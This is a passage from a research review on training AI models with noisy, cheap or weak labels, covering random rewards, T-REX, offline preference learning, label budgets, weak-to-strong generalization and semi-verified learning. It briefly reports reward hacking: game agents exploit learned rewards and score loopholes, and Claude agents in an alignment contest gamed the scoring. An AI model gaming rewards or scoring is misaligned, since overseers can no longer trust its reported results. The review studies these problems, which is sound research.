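The later version gained more from the same data, so the difference must come from what it had already learned. Mao and colleagues conclude that random training can bring out abilities that a model has but rarely uses. In another test, they replaced the problems with random tokens. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem, but hardly changed without that instruction.

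The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. Finding the one model that reached 80% requires testing all 16 on problems with known answers, and that test provides the information the rewards lacked. The average gain is a fairer measure of what random rewards achieve.

These results do not mean that feedback quality is unimportant. In a February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability. Experiments on noisy feedback should therefore include a random-reward baseline, several model families and new test problems. Without them, a method may seem to tolerate bad labels when the model would have improved without any labels. The same caution applies to preference training, where Lee and colleagues' model improved at maths even when it learned to prefer wrong answers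 to right ones.

### Which contrast explains which difference?

Most of the differences have one main cause, and a developer can often remove the problem without switching methods.

| Problem | Main cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh and lenient raters distort the ranking | Scores from different raters | Have one rater score every answer to a prompt |
| The margin can grow without limit | DPO with one label per pair | Collect several labels, or distil a reward model |
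| Weak chosen answers hold the model back | Probably the lack of a reward model | Filter pairs by estimated quality |
| No attempt earns a reward | Learning only from new attempts | Add expert answers or give partial credit |
| The model exploits a judge's mistakes | Repeated new attempts | Recheck the judge on the model's latest answers |

The third row is the least certain because Morimura and colleagues' comparison of RLHF with DPO changed both the reward model and the source of answers. A cleaner test would train one reward model and use it both to score a fixed set of answers and to guide reinforcement learning.

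Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards with both fixed answers and new attempts, and the size of the gain depended heavily on the starting model. These gains do not fit any of the three contrasts.

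## What have experiments in games and robot control shown?

Games and simulated robots allow a more direct test of learning from poor examples than text does, because a program can measure how good any behaviour is. A game keeps score, and a simulator records how far a robot has walked. Researchers can choose the quality of the examples, which are runs such as one complete game, and hide the true score during training. They can then use that score to check whether the trained agent did better than the examples. The rule an agent uses to choose its actions is called a policy.

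### Inferring the goal from poor attempts

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which has three steps:

1. Rank a few poor runs from worst to best.
2. Train a network to give each moment of a run a reward, so that better runs get higher totals. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with a run's total reward as its score.
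3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this reward as it can.

Most earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning looked for a reward under which the demonstrations were nearly the best possible behaviour, so poor demonstrations produced a poor agent. Even a reward of zero everywhere would meet this condition, because it makes all runs equally good, but ranking one run above another rules it out. Suppose three runs of a walking robot cover 1, 2 and 4 metres and are ranked in that order, from worst to best. A reward for forward movement fits the ranking, and an agent that covers 15 metres would earn more than any of the three. But if the robot also leaned further forward in the better runs, a reward for leaning would fit just as well, and the agent might learn to fall over.

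For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 runs from an agent at different points in its training. Twelve runs allow only 66 comparisons, so they compared thousands of short clips from the runs, and they hid the on-screen score. The table shows the true scores from the best of three training attempts for each method.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
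| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, but it sometimes scored well without having inferred the goal. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the agent scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

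The results for walking robots were also mixed. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX learned from only the nine worst runs, the best of which covered a distance of 3.7. It reached 15.1, close to the 15.9 of an agent trained on the true reward. For the four-legged Ant, the best of 40 demonstrations covered 54.6, but T-REX covered only 7.3 because the learned reward matched the true one less closely.

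T-REX could often learn from rankings that contained many errors. On Hopper, it tolerated about 15% wrong pairs. When crowdworkers ranked the Atari runs, their majority labels were right on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. On Beam Rider, 54 labels worked as well as the true ranking even though 37% of them were wrong. If those errors had been random, the labels would have been only as useful as about four correct ones. The workers probably made most of their mistakes on runs of similar quality, where the order matters little. On Enduro, where 41% of the labels were wrong, the agent scored almost nothing.

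For Hopper and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, Brown and colleagues ranked the runs by when the learning agent had produced them, so no one had to judge them. T-REX still beat the best demonstration at every level of quality they tried. Like the rule that prefers the larger model's answer, this ranking depends only on where each example came from.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

D-REX produces a ranking from unranked demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first trained an agent to imitate the demonstrations. They then replaced a growing share of its actions with random ones, from 2% up to 100% in the Atari games, and ranked runs with less noise above runs with more. Finally, they used T-REX to learn a reward function from this ranking and trained a new agent on that reward.

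The D-REX agent beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Beam Rider, for example, it scored 7,220, while the best demonstration scored 2,216. It failed in Pong, and in Q*bert it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In every game but Pong, it also beat an agent that earned one point for each moment it stayed alive, so D-REX had usually learned more than how to survive.

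Brown and colleagues proved that an agent trained on a learned reward will beat the demonstrator if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > behaviour gap + 2e/(1 − γ)

A return is the total true reward of a run, discounted by a factor of γ per step. The largest error in the learned reward at any moment is e, and the behaviour gap measures how differently the trained agent and the best possible agent spend their time. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 points to the right-hand side. Beating a poor demonstrator is therefore easier than beating a nearly perfect one, which would require a nearly perfect learned reward.

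D-REX depends on noise making behaviour steadily worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that this may not hold in more complex tasks, and that a reward learned in advance can mislead an agent in unfamiliar situations. Its method instead infers how skilled each demonstrator was. Noise can also lead the reward to penalise anything that random actions cause, such as jerky movement, whether or not it matters for the task.

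### Preferences over stored behaviour

T-REX and D-REX both need a lot of new practice, up to 50 million frames per Atari game. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a hospital it could harm patients. Offline reinforcement learning avoids new practice by training only on recorded runs.

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, took pairs of clips from stored runs and asked which was better. They trained several reward models on these labels and chose the next pair where the models disagreed most. They then used the learned reward for offline reinforcement learning. On five tasks, the improvement over random behaviour was between 86% and 114% of that achieved with the true reward. In most tests, the labels were generated from the true reward, so they were unusually clean.

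Agents could learn a desired behaviour even when the stored data did not include it. In one dataset, a point moved between random places in an open space. After one of the researchers compared some clips, the agent learned to circle anticlockwise, which no stored run did. Agents trained on 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole on it learned to balance the pole or spin it in either direction, depending on the preferences.

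Both results required joining pieces of stored runs in a new order. This works only if the stored runs contain the necessary movements, because better feedback cannot supply missing ones. On HalfCheetah, with data from random behaviour, learning from preferences did slightly better than learning from the true reward, but the latter scored only 11. With data from a moderately skilled agent, the same algorithm scored about 4,100.

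### Why worse behaviour needs more preferences

The coverage condition makes this limit precise by dividing how often the best policy takes each step by how often that step appears in the data. If the policy takes a step 20% of the time and it makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 20. If a step the policy takes never appears in the data, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee fails.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn from comparisons to do about as well as any policy that the data covers, even if the data covers little else. Because they allow the reward to depend on a whole run, the data must cover whole runs, which can be far more demanding than covering individual steps. If a good run needs ten correct steps and each appears half the time, independently of the others, only one stored run in 1,024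 gets all ten right.

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024), the limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy has two parts. One comes from errors in predicting what each action leads to, and more preferences cannot reduce it. The other comes from errors in the learned reward and is proportional to

C/√N

where N is the number of preferences and C grows as coverage gets worse. Doubling C therefore takes about four times as many preferences to reach the same guarantee.

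Pace and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small artificial task by varying the policy that generated the stored runs from optimal to very poor. The worse the policy, the more preferences the agent needed to come within 20 points of the best score on a 100-point scale. The exception was when every stored run was optimal, because the runs were then so alike that comparing them revealed little about what made them good. Some poor behaviour is therefore useful as a contrast, though an agent with purely optimal data could simply imitate it.

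They also developed Sim-OPRL, a method that needs fewer preferences. It learns a model of the environment from the stored runs, simulates new runs by policies that might be the best, and asks the expert to compare those. In a simulation of treating patients with sepsis, it needed 225 preferences, against 642 when the expert compared stored runs. A method that could try treatments directly in the sepsis simulation needed only 75. The reduction depends on how accurate the learned model is. If the model's errors alone account for 15 of the 20 points the policy is allowed to lose, then in theory, the method needs nine times as many preferences as when they account for 5.

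### Benchmarks that barely need a reward

Many standard tests give little evidence about reward learning, because agents do well on them without a meaningful reward. Shin and colleagues trained agents on each of 17 stored datasets with the true reward, a reward of zero, and a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. On 12 of the datasets, the better of the two uninformative rewards lowered the score by less than 25%. The table shows five of the datasets.

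| Stored behaviour | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed quality | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| HalfCheetah, moderate skill | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 |
| Medium-sized maze, random goals | 135 | 31 | 35 |

This is unsurprising with purely expert data, since the algorithm they used turns into imitation when every reward is zero. The expert row also shows that a tie can be misleading, because expert data produced a much worse agent than moderate data even with the true reward. The algorithm was apparently failing for some reason other than the reward.

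In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that agents could beat both imitation and the policy that produced the data, even when the reward was the negative of the true one. They explain this with a small grid that contains a key and some lava. Runs that touch the lava end early, while runs that reach the key can stay there indefinitely. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about anything the data doesn't show, so they treat the time after an early ending as the worst possible outcome. The agent therefore prefers long runs, and the longest ones reach the key.

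The agent can thus succeed if either the reward is right or the data is biased towards good behaviour. But if the data is biased towards bad behaviour, even the correct reward may not help. Li and colleagues add that more varied data can make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward, because the agent has more ways to act while staying within the behaviour in the data. They recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, much as experiments on language models need a random-reward baseline.

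### Expert demonstrations and conflicting judges

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used expert demonstrations to narrow the search before collecting any preferences. Their method, BRIDGE, first trains a policy to imitate the expert. It then keeps only policies whose behavior is within a set distance of the imitation's, chosen so that the expert's own policy is very probably among them. This distance shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. BRIDGE then collects preferences between the remaining policies whose comparison is most uncertain, and discards the policies that those preferences rule out.

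In four simulated tasks, BRIDGE lost less reward during learning than imitation alone or preferences alone. With weaker demonstrations, the set of policies shrank less and the benefit was smaller. When Macuglia and colleagues made the set too small, it could exclude the best policy. The theory assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so BRIDGE suits cases with a few examples known to be excellent, whereas T-REX can start from examples that are all poor. RLHF is similar to BRIDGE in that the penalty β also keeps the model close to one trained on demonstrations.

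*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement among judges with different standards. A single reward model has to average those standards, so *PrefMoE* instead trains four scoring networks on top of a shared one, with a router that sets how much each contributes to the score of a given run. The labels for walking and maze tasks came from 100 crowdworkers.

| Reward model | Walking and running | Mazes | Robot arm |
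|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 60.7 | 25.6 | 62.7 |
| Same, with suspect labels filtered out | 67.3 | 30.8 | 62.5 |
| Scores whole runs, one scoring network | 77.4 | 48.6 | 73.4 |
| *PrefMoE*, four scoring networks | 84.3 | 55.0 | 74.6 |

Looking at whole runs helped more than adding scoring networks did. The extra networks made almost no difference with labels from only 10 annotators, but their advantage grew with the number of annotators, as one would expect if they were capturing different standards. They also helped against random errors. After Yuan and colleagues flipped a further 30% of the labels, *PrefMoE* kept 88% of its walking score, while the single network kept 74%. The comparison did not include a constant reward as a control, although Shin and colleagues had found that the reward hardly mattered on several of the same walking datasets. The large differences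 between reward models suggest that it did matter here.

### What may not hold for text

T-REX works best on tasks where doing more of the same thing keeps improving the result. A robot that has learned to move forward can keep improving by going faster, but adding detail to an answer eventually makes it worse, as adding bold did for the model that bolded nearly every word.

Wrong rewards work only when failures end a run early. In text, a wrong answer can be as long as a right one, so there is little reason to expect the same protection. Adding noise is also a poor way to rank text, because random words produce gibberish, and a reward model could learn to reject gibberish without learning anything about good reasoning. Answers from a weaker model are a closer equivalent, but the reward model might learn to recognize their style instead of their quality.

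Data coverage probably also matters differently for language models. Most of the agents in these experiments had learned only from their data or their own practice, while a language model may already have learned from pretraining an answer that appears in none of its preference data.

The failures may be more relevant to text than the successes. Even with correct rankings, T-REX could not learn Hero, Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman, in which a player has to find a way through a maze while balancing several aims. Long tasks for language models often have similar requirements. Researchers noticed these failures immediately because the games have scores, but most writing has no true score that would show when a learned reward is wrong.

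## How should a budget be split between cheap and expert labels?

Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 changes to a company's software every day. A senior engineer could judge any one of them by reading the code and running the tests, but at an hour per change, the company would need 125 engineers to judge them all. Much of the difficulty of overseeing AI is that people could judge any one output, given enough time, but don't have enough time to judge every output.

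Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI where good judgment is scarce. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) treats it as a problem of cost, citing the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris for this view. On this view, a developer decides how much human time each output gets, which limits how subtle a flaw reviewers can catch. Some outputs may be too hard for anyone to judge at any price. For those, the model has to learn from judges weaker than itself.

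### If cheap labels were wrong at random

With random flips at rate ε, a label is worth (1 − 2ε)² correct ones. A cheap label that costs a tenth as much as an expert label is therefore better value whenever

(1 − 2ε)² > 1/10

which means a flip rate below about 34%. At a flip rate of 20%, a dollar spent on cheap labels buys 3.6 times as much information as a dollar spent on experts. At 40%, it buys only 0.4 times as much.

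By this arithmetic, splitting a budget makes sense only if the cheap labels run out or stop helping. Otherwise each kind of label adds information at a constant rate, so the kind that is better value for the first dollar is also better value for the last, and the whole budget should go to it. Cheap labels stop helping when the cheap judges make the same mistakes, because the model learns those mistakes too.

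By the same arithmetic, it is better to have cheap judges label different pairs than to have several label the same pair. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and the majority label is worth about 0.63 correct labels. Three labels on different pairs are worth 1.08. *Don’t Label Twice* (2024) proves a similar result for testing, where collecting one noisy label for each of many examples is the best way to find the better of two classifiers. Repeated labels make more sense when pairs are scarce, or when the developer wants to know how often judges disagree.

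### Measuring the trade-off

Mallen and Belrose measured the trade-off on yes-or-no questions from standard language tests, which cover subjects such as science and everyday social situations. The cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model that they had first trained on 8,000 correct answers. They then used SFT to train the much larger Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, ending each stage when results on held-out examples stopped improving. They priced a correct label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10, in an imaginary currency because a real expert label could cost far more than a dollar.

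The table shows the best mix found at each budget, averaged over three tests. The numbers of labels are calculated from the prices, assuming the developer spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Cheap share of labels | Cheap labels | Expert labels | Cheap share of spending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 170 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | about 1,220 | about 135 | 47% | 77% |
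| $1,025 | 30% | about 420 | about 980 | 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels should be cheap ones, though they take up less than half of the money. With $1,025, cheap labels take up only a very small share of the spending.

Mallen and Belrose divide budgets into three regimes. With very little money, a developer can't buy enough cheap labels for the model to learn all it can from them, so the whole budget should go on cheap labels. With a great deal of money, the developer can buy enough expert labels to train the model fully and needs no cheap ones. In between, the developer can afford enough cheap labels but not enough expert ones. Most of the model's early learning then comes from cheap labels, and once they stop helping, the remaining money is better spent on expert labels.

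The boundaries are approximate. In a test on five tasks, the best choice at $1,024 was to buy no cheap labels, whereas a mix with 30% cheap labels was still best on average over three tasks. The exact mix may also not matter much near a boundary. Two variants of the method also reached 82% at $1,025 with 90% cheap labels, which would mean spending about $485 on cheap labels, compared with $42 at 30%.

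Changes to the training method sometimes helped as much as a better mix of cheap and expert labels. Putting two worked examples before each question raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65, and from 82% to 84% at $1,025. Whether those examples had cheap or correct labels made little difference. In another variant, experts labeled the questions on which the model was least certain after training on cheap labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but did not help at larger budgets, and training has to pause while the experts work.

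### How the best mix shifts

Better cheap labels reduce the need for expert labels at moderate budgets. When Mallen and Belrose replaced their 0.5B cheap labeller with a 4B model, cheap labels alone became more effective, and mixing them with expert labels had less of an advantage. The price of cheap labels mattered less than one might expect, since the three regimes appeared at all three prices they tried.

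Larger models need fewer expert labels. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments on MMLU, the cheap labels were about 70% accurate. Training on 256 to 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but it elicited most of the knowledge in the 70B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts, which left no room for cheap labels to help. The GPT-4o-mini result is hard to interpret because OpenAI may have already trained the model for this kind of question, and the service may use methods that Mallen and Belrose could not replicate.

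A few correct labels are enough when the model can already produce the right answers and only has to learn what the developer is asking for. A developer with a strong model and a familiar task may therefore do best with a small set of excellent labels. A model that has to learn something new, such as an organisation's own standards for a good legal memo, will probably need more labels.

### From yes-or-no questions to preferences

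Mallen and Belrose did not study preference data, so applying their results to it is an inference. The closest match to what they studied is a reward model, which is also a kind of classifier. DPO and RLHF change what the model writes, so they can magnify small label errors in a way that training on yes-or-no questions cannot. Preference training may therefore need a larger share of expert labels than the table suggests, though no experiment of the same design has tested this.

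The evidence also has other limits. The cheap labels came from a small model, and a hurried person may make different mistakes. The tasks were short and resembled text the models had seen in pretraining, whereas developers most need help judging long, difficult work. The models used to compare sizes came from different training pipelines. Mallen and Belrose add that their tests were not reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%, where experts might matter more because they can settle unusual cases.

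The budgets also exclude the cost of the 8,000 correct answers used to train the cheap labeller. At $1 each, these answers would cost about twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving this cost out is reasonable if the small model only stands in for a cheap human judge, but a developer who plans to train a cheap labeller has to pay for those answers.

### When there are no expert labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how far a strong model can get when a much weaker one provides all its labels. At OpenAI, they trained small models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The small models stood in for people who might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered:

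(student − weak supervisor) ÷ (same student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

A student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap between its supervisor's 60% and the 90% it would have scored with correct labels.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for trusting its own confident answers |
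| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with a small difference in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Extra training without labels |

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, even though they were trained to match the supervisors' labels. As with Ye and colleagues' larger models, this is probably because the students had already learned most of the skill in pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof in a simplified setting and tests on hundreds of partly trained models.

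The worst results came from reward modeling, the task closest to this report's subject. A reward model trained on weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the improvement that correct labels would have added. Weak labels may therefore be a poorer substitute for correct ones in preference data than in ordinary classification.

Students also learned their supervisors' errors if training went on too long. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Using correct labels to choose the best stopping point improved the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tests and 5 on preferences. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because their experiment assumes that no correct labels exist. A developer with a few hundred expert labels could legitimately use them to decide when to stop training,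 and this may be among the best uses for them.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. The weak supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right), and the strong model must not train on the weak labels for too long. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model first estimates whether it can already answer correctly, and training uses the weak label only where it seems necessary.

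### Do the gains carry over?

Later experiments closed much more of the gap, but the improvements often failed to carry over to new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a contest on the same problem, with a 0.5B model supervising a 4B one on chat data. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the scoring in ways it had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement disappeared in production.

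Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found the same weakness in reward models. They trained a small model on half of a preference dataset, had it label the other half, and trained an 8B model on those labels. They tested the 8B model on other datasets meant to capture the same quality, such as helpfulness. In one case, it beat the small model by 1.5 points on its training dataset but by only 0.5 points on another dataset.

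In another case, the student recovered 1,538% of the gap on its own dataset but had a slightly negative net improvement on a different one. The percentage is so large mainly because the measure becomes unstable when correct labels are hardly better than weak ones. Le and colleagues got better transfer by penalising changes to the model's internal activity, which kept it closer to what it had learned in pretraining. This method came first or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons, though it still sometimes made the student worse than its supervisor on new data.

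Doing without labels altogether is riskier still. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels or only labels for easy questions. They made the tasks more realistic in three ways:

- They added features that had nothing to do with the truth, such as flattery or unusual punctuation.
- They used training data in which nearly every example was of one kind, as when almost all recorded computer commands are safe.
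- They mixed maths problems with political opinions, on which a model ought to be uncertain.

No method coped reliably with all three. One treated every politically liberal answer as correct. Canavan and colleagues did not test SFT on weak labels, so their results don't directly contradict those of Burns and colleagues. But they point out that a developer who has no correct labels for the real task may not notice such a failure until it causes serious harm. Some of the budget should therefore pay for expert labels used only for checking.

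### Small models as annotators

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, are more optimistic about weak labels for preference data. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out preferences. Tao and Li argue that this measure means little when those preferences are unreliable, so they judged what the trained models wrote instead.

In one experiment, researchers trained OPT-125M, a model tiny even by 2022 standards, on half of the HH-RLHF pairs and used it to label the other half. They then trained larger models on either its labels or the original human ones, and scored those models' answers with a separate reward model.

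| Model trained | Score with the small model's labels | Score with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |

The small model's labels did slightly better every time, and GPT-4 rated the two sets of answers about equal. When only a sixteenth of the data, about 6,250 pairs, had human labels for the small model to learn from, the result for OPT-1.3B was still close (4.31 against 4.37). GPT-4's labels, given without training on the dataset, led to a score of 4.52. Evidently, a cheap model trained on the task can provide labels as useful as those from an expensive model without that training.

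The experiment compared two cheap sources of labels, a small model and crowdworkers, so it doesn't show that experts are unnecessary. The small model's labels matched the crowdworkers' on only 60.6% of pairs. Where they differed, the scoring model's result matched the small model's label 44% of the time, which suggests that many of these pairs were close and that neither source was reliable on them.

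The measure may also not be very sensitive to the labels. When Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B only on pairs where the small model contradicted the human label, its score still rose from about 2.2 to 4.0. Each model went through SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, and SFT alone may explain much of the rise, since even the worse answer in a pair was usually better than what the untrained model could write.

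### Sending the hard pairs to people

If most pairs are easy, a developer can let an AI judge handle those and save people for the rest. *RLTHF* describes how to find the hard ones without knowing the right labels:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o.
3. It keeps the labels on which they agree strongly and reverses those on which they disagree most.
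4. People label pairs from the remaining region of disagreement.
5. A new reward model trains on the people's labels, each counted several times, together with the labels most likely to be right. The cycle then repeats.

People labelled 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 7% of the Reddit summaries. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. The researchers then relabelled all the data with this reward model and used the new labels for DPO. The table shows how often the resulting model's answers beat the SFT model's, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

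| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The same number of human labels helped much more on selected pairs than on random ones. How the labels were used in training mattered as much as which pairs people labeled, because a few hundred good labels have little effect if thousands of bad ones outweigh them. With each human label counted only once and the doubtful AI labels kept in the data, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

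The 6–7% figure is probably optimistic for real annotators. Accuracy near 90% is surprisingly high for HH-RLHF, given how often people disagree about its pairs. If the team simulated annotators using human labels it had already corrected with a reward model, those labels would have been unusually consistent and easy for another reward model to predict.

Routing also tends to miss biases that the reward model learned from the AI judge. It sends people the pairs on which the two disagree, so people will rarely see the pairs that both get wrong because of a shared bias. A developer could guard against this by also sending people some random pairs, though these are a less efficient way to correct labels.

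### What expert judgment costs now

AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) put typical pay for AI training work in December 2026 at $35–150 an hour, with a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates. Specialists can earn much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists median rates from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are the rates offered to workers, and developers presumably pay more because the platforms need a margin.

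The price of a label depends on how long it takes. A specialist who earns $150 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each pair costs $50 per label. GPT-4o's scores for the original Tülu 3 preference data cost roughly 4 cents a prompt. In this example, an expert label costs over a thousand times as much as an AI label, whereas Mallen and Belrose assumed it costs ten times as much.

When an expert label costs a thousand times as much as an AI label, random errors in the AI labels hardly affect how the budget should be split, because the AI label would be better value at any flip rate below about 48%. Almost the only reason to pay experts is that AI judges make some mistakes consistently. Experts should therefore label the kinds of pair where such mistakes are likely, and check whether they have occurred.

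At these prices, labeling 20,000 pairs would cost about $740 with AI and $1 million with experts. Having experts label 6% of the pairs, as in *RLTHF*'s test on HH-RLHF, would cost $60,000. A developer with $10,000 could buy AI labels for every pair and expert labels for about 185 of them, less than 1%.

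## How can a few expert judgments correct a mass of cheap ones?

Even if experts can label only 1% of the pairs in a dataset, their labels can show which of the patterns in the cheap labels is the right one. This takes far fewer expert labels than learning the right pattern from scratch, because the cheap labels have already narrowed the possibilities to a few.

### Narrowing the truth to a short list

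*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which only a share α of the examples is sound. The rest can be anything, including random noise, a shared bias or sabotage. If α is one half or less, no method can find the truth from the data alone. Suppose half the examples are real and the other half are fakes that follow the same pattern, shifted by a large amount. The two halves look equally genuine, and more data makes both patterns clearer without showing which is real.

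A method can still return both answers. Charikar and colleagues proved that for many problems, such as estimating an average, an efficient algorithm can produce a short list of candidates, at least one of them close to the truth. Bad examples that resemble the good ones do little harm, and those that differ sharply from them can be detected as a separate group. The list stays short because only a few separate groups can each make up a share α of the data, at most two if α is one half and ten if it is a tenth.

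A number of trusted examples proportional to log(m) is enough to choose from the list of m candidates, so doubling the list's length adds only a fixed number of examples. Charikar and colleagues use the term "semi-verified learning" for combining a small trusted dataset with a large untrusted one in this way.

The final answer can be no better than the best candidate on the list. When the task is to estimate an average, the guaranteed error grows roughly as 1/√α, where α is the share of sound data, so reducing that share from 30% to 1% makes the error about five times as large. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough lists, which left the final answer rough too, and that the question of how best to combine the two kinds of data remained open. The original proofs also assume a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have,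 so they can guide work on language models but don't guarantee its results.

### A crowd in which most judges are wrong

Suppose 100 judges compare pairs of summaries. Thirty choose the more accurate summary, and the other 70 always choose the longer one, which is also more accurate in 80% of pairs.

| Pairs | Share of data | Votes for the better summary | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better summary is longer | 80% | 100 of 100 | Right |
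| Better summary is shorter | 20% | 30 of 100 | Wrong |

The majority is wrong on every pair where length and accuracy conflict, even though 86% of the votes overall are correct. The votes alone can't reveal this, because they would be the same if length were what mattered and the 30 had misunderstood the task.

A few expert judgments can show which judges to trust. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016), the developer first groups the judges by how they rate. If at least 30% of the judges are reliable, they form one large group, and at most three separate groups can be that large. The developer then rates a few items and keeps the group whose ratings best match the developer's.

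In the example, the expert's checks are most useful on pairs where the groups disagree. If the expert sides with the sound group on 80% of those pairs, allowing for some honest disagreement, checking 11 of them identifies the sound group about 99% of the time. With randomly chosen pairs, the expert would need to check about 55, because the groups disagree on only one in five.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved their result for ratings of single items, where the aim is to pick out the best ones. In practice each judge rates only a few items, so two judges may have no items in common. Their algorithm therefore looks for a simple pattern across the whole table of ratings, since sound judges should rank items in nearly the same order even if some are harsher than others. If the numbers of judges and items grow together, the work required of each judge and of the developer does not increase. But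 the number of ratings needed from each judge grows as 1/α³, where α is the fraction of judges who are sound, so the guarantee requires 27 times as many when 10% of judges are sound as when 30% are. The developer's work grows much more slowly as α falls.

Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, remove bad judges step by step. If a share α of the judges is sound, and each sound judge errs with probability at most η, then the share who are wrong about an item can't be expected to exceed

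1 − (1 − η)α

With α = 30% and η = 1%, this threshold is 70.3%. When more than 70.3% of judges agree, the developer can accept their answer. When fewer agree, the developer asks a trusted expert and drops every judge who got the item wrong. Whichever side is wrong, this removes at least 29.7% of the crowd, nearly all of them bad judges. In the summary example, one disputed pair would remove all 70 bad judges. The number of expert answers therefore doesn't have to grow with the dataset.

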